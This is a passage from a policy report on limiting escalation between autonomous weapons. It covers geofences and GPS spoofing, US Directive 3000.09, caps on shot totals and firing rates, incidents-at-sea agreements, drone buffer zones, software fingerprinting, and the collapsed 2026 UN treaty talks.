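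A geofence is a boundary stored in a weapon's software that the weapon must not attack beyond. Its reliability depends on how accurately the weapon can determine its own position. In June 2017, satellite receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an inland airport, probably because someone was transmitting false signals. A weapon misled in this way might attack outside its zone or fail to attack inside it.

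A weapon can ignore satellites and estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows over time. If a boat's estimate can drift by 2 kilometres an hour and its patrol zone is 30 kilometres wide, a careful designer would make it stay further inside the boundary as the error grew. After seven and a half hours, the error could reach 15 kilometres, and beyond that the boat might be outside the zone even if its estimate put it at the centre.

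| Safeguard | Effect of jamming | Effect of false satellite positions |
|---|---|---|
| Recall order | The order never arrives | A recalled weapon may go to the wrong place |
| Permission that lapses | The weapon stops attacking | None |
| Time limit | None | None, if the weapon has its own clock |
| Geofence | The weapon must estimate its position | The weapon may attack outside its zone |
| Small battery or fuel tank | None | None on how far it can travel |

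Physical limits are the hardest for an enemy or the owner to defeat, whereas software limits are easy to remove. For years the Chinese drone maker DJI blocked its civilian drones from flying in restricted American airspace, but in January 2025 it replaced the block with a warning.

### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense sets its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off, and testers must assume an enemy who adapts. The directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure.

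A weapon that has lost its link cannot receive instructions from an operator, so the rule in effect requires it to stop. But the rule applies only once the weapon goes beyond what the commander intended, and a commander may intend it to operate over a large area for a long time. The 2012 version was stricter for armed drones under human control, which could not attack any target after losing contact unless a person had already selected it. The 2023 text does not include this restriction, though a drone designed to pick new targets would count as autonomous and might need special approval.

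Three senior officials must give that approval before development and again before the weapon enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an urgent case. Supervised weapons need no approval if they strike equipment to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exemption for uncrewed craft matters most for flash war. It could cover autonomous escorts like those imagined earlier for the Global Hawk, provided someone could stop them in time. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed craft.

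Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how the Pentagon applies it, because officials would not say which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked in a letter (2026) how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries might exploit incidents involving autonomous weapons.

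Congress may settle some of this by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would require ways to stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms that restore manual control, and a central record of malfunctions and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the House of Representatives has passed its own version, but Liang notes that the House text leaves more to the Pentagon.

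CSIS wants the directive to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons as well as the weapons. This matters for escalation because a geofence on each drone does not limit a program that decides how many drones to send.

### Limits that one side can impose alone

One side can end an exchange by itself, because the loop gain falls to zero if either side stops replying.

Suppose the two swarms from the earlier model meet again. The western swarm fires 1.2 shots for each one it receives, the eastern swarm fires 1.1, and the eastern swarm opens with ten shots. Without limits, the western swarm fires more than 4,000 shots in 34 seconds. Capping its replies at 50 shots each would stop the growth from the seventh round, but the swarms would keep exchanging 50 and 55 shots until they ran out. A limit on the total works better. If the western software must get a person's approval after 100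 shots, it stops during its fifth reply, about ten seconds in.

The eastern swarm might keep firing anyway, so the limit should not apply to shooting down missiles and drones that are about to hit something. Interceptions give the other side little to retaliate for. Leaving them out of the total also prevents an enemy from using up the 100 shots with decoys. Unlike a deterrent threat, this limit works even if the enemy doesn't know about it, so the side that sets it can keep the number secret.

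Limits on the rate of fire give people time to intervene. Each round lasts as long as both sides take to reply, so either side can slow the exchange by delaying its own replies. If the western swarm waits a minute before each reply and the eastern swarm replies within a second, the exchange grows about sevenfold in seven minutes instead of a hundredfold in 34 seconds. In 1979, officers needed roughly seven minutes to be confident that NORAD's alarm was false.

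Requiring human approval to widen an attack may be the most useful limit. A swarm could intercept incoming weapons and return fire against uncrewed craft, up to a set total, on its own, but would need a person's approval to attack a crewed ship or anything on land. If jamming blocked the approval, that attack would not happen.

Armed forces keep such settings secret, so outsiders can't tell how common they are. After the accidents of 2003, the US Air Force imposed a blunt version by banning Patriot batteries from firing without permission.

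### Agreements between rivals

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other so often that collisions became common. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships to stay well clear of each other and bans them from aiming their guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other in mock attacks. It also requires captains to use agreed signals and each navy to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met almost every year to go through complaints in private, even when relations were bad.

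The agreement reduced accidents and reckless behaviour but could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement also tells ships to remain "well clear" without setting a minimum distance, because the two sides could not agree on one. Programmers would need a specific distance to apply this rule to autonomous ships, because it relies on a captain's judgement.

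In April 2014, 21 navies adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which advises captions not to aim weapons or fire-control radars at others and provides standard radio phrases. The code is voluntary and does not cover coast guards. China and Japan adopted it, but it did not prevent the radar incidents near Okinawa in December 2025. Taiwan is not a member of the group that wrote the code.

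Rules like these could suit machines better than captains, since software follows a list of phrases exactly and does not get angry. They would also have prevented the hypothetical battle in which one navy's boats tracked intruders with radar and the other's fired on anything that tracked them, because a ban on tracking with fire-control radars would have removed the trigger without either navy having to publish its instructions.

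Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which governments would share information about their deployments of military systems that use machine learning. He and Scharre suggested the idea in 2021, along with marking autonomous craft and agreeing on areas the craft would not enter. Horowitz thinks it could grow out of the talks that the United States and China already hold on incidents at sea. As with the 1972 agreement, regular meetings might matter more than the rules, because officers would have a reason to fix a recurring malfunction if they had to explain it every year.

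Hotlines are too slow to stop an exchange between machines. They help in step 4, when leaders are deciding what the exchange meant, but only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

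The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that detects attacks and all conventional weapons, and neither government has to prove compliance. Horowitz thinks it shows that the two countries share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants.

### Would an agreed pause help whoever is ahead?

Rivals could copy the market's circuit breakers with a shared stop signal. Either government could send it, and the weapons on both sides would hold their fire for ten minutes, except to shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Keeping the pause this short would limit how much it protected the leading side's recent gains or helped the losing side recover. In the earlier example of drones hunting missile launchers, a day-long pause could matter a great deal, but in ten minutes the drones would destroy fewer than one launcher in a hundred.

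A more serious worry is that the enemy will ignore the signal. Suppose a pause that both sides respect removes a 5% chance of a war costing 1,000, which is worth 50 on average, and an enemy who ignores it destroys boats worth 10. Let *h* be the chance that the enemy respects it. Pausing is better whenever

50*h* > 10 × (1 − *h*),

which means that *h* must be above about 17%. If the enemy could use the pause to sink a frigate worth 200, *h* would have to be above 80%. A shared pause is therefore much easier to accept where only uncrewed craft are within range. Jamming would also stop the signal from arriving, so weapons would still need limits of their own.

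### Keeping autonomous weapons out of some places

Keeping drones apart gives people time to react, and it requires no software. In September 2018, North and South Korea agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from the Military Demarcation Line between them in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. In the west, drones on opposite sides would therefore be at least 20 kilometres apart, a distance that a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover. Each side can also use radar to check whether the other complies, although small drones are hard to detect.

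The agreement held for a few years. In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and South Korea sent its own drones into the North in response. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite. North Korea then abandoned it, and the South suspended the rest in June 2024, so the limits disappeared as the danger of war grew.

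Governments don't agree on which places need limits. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he approved fire on the wrong location and two American Rangers were wounded. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. That makes sense for avoiding wrong targets, but the open ocean is one of the worst places to use them if the aim is to avoid a flash war, because the navies of nuclear powers meet there in peacetime.

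A rule that depended on time as well as place could satisfy both concerns. Governments could keep armed autonomous craft out of disputed waters until fighting began, and patrol there with crewed ships or unarmed drones. Patrols exist partly to assert a claim, and an unarmed boat can do that. But a government expecting war would want its weapons in position beforehand, so governments would be most tempted to break the rule in a crisis.

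Marking autonomous craft, for example with a light of an agreed colour, would let a captain know that there was no crew aboard to frighten with a warning shot. But knowing that nobody would be hurt might encourage people to sink the craft. An owner could also mark a boat falsely, and nobody could tell from outside.

### Can anyone check the software?

Limits on things that people can see are easier to verify than limits on software. Sceptics of arms control argue that software is impossible to verify, because an owner can show inspectors one version and install another an hour later. This is a strong argument against treaties that limit code, but satellites and radar can find armed boats in a forbidden zone, and inspectors can measure a fuel tank or count the missiles a drone carries. For some rules, such as a ban on autonomous attacks against crewed ships, the attack itself would reveal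 the violation, as long as investigators can establish that no person ordered it.

Cryptography could help investigators check which software a weapon was running without making the code public. A government can run its control software through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, then publish only the fingerprint. Changing a single character of the code would produce a different fingerprint. After an incident, a neutral expert could compute the fingerprint of the code recovered from the wreck and compare it with the published one. In a related proposal from 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested that armed forces keep sealed records of each attack so that inspectors could later confirm that a person had ordered it.

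Neither method would prevent an incident, and both fail if the wreck sinks or the government refuses to open its records. But they would make an honest claim of malfunction more believable than Russia's explanation of the missile it fired near the British RC-135. They would also help investigators find out whether a third party had tampered with the weapon.

### What restraint costs

The Belfer Center argues for fully autonomous weapons around Taiwan on the grounds that weapons which stop when jammed would lose the battle. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Both arguments are persuasive for wars that have already started, but less so for a peacetime patrol, where holding fire puts only some boats at risk.

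So peacetime limits have the fewest drawbacks, but a government could lift them once fighting began. The danger would then come when it lifted them. Requiring the head of government to order the change and announce it publicly would slow it down and let rivals see a software change that would otherwise be invisible. However, the announcement could look like preparation for an attack, as mobilisation did in 1914.

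### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and a person able to switch them off. These limits are meant to protect civilians, but they would also reduce the damage a faulty weapon could do before anyone stopped it. The ban on unpredictable weapons would address step 2 only if it covered how weapons behave against a rival's machines.

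Governments have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. An expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its draft had called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish negotiating it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

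The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia did so on 21 November, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The members instead agreed to keep working until 2028 on a text that may not be legally binding. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty.

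The United States prefers voluntary commitments, such as its political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Horowitz says 60 countries have endorsed. China and Russia have not. Britain's policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Russia says existing law is enough. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they have started. A swarm with a recall function would be legal under that ban even if jamming made the function useless.

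The chair of the expert group, Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some countries might negotiate a treaty elsewhere if the talks failed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Several European countries have since begun to leave that treaty because they fear a Russian attack.
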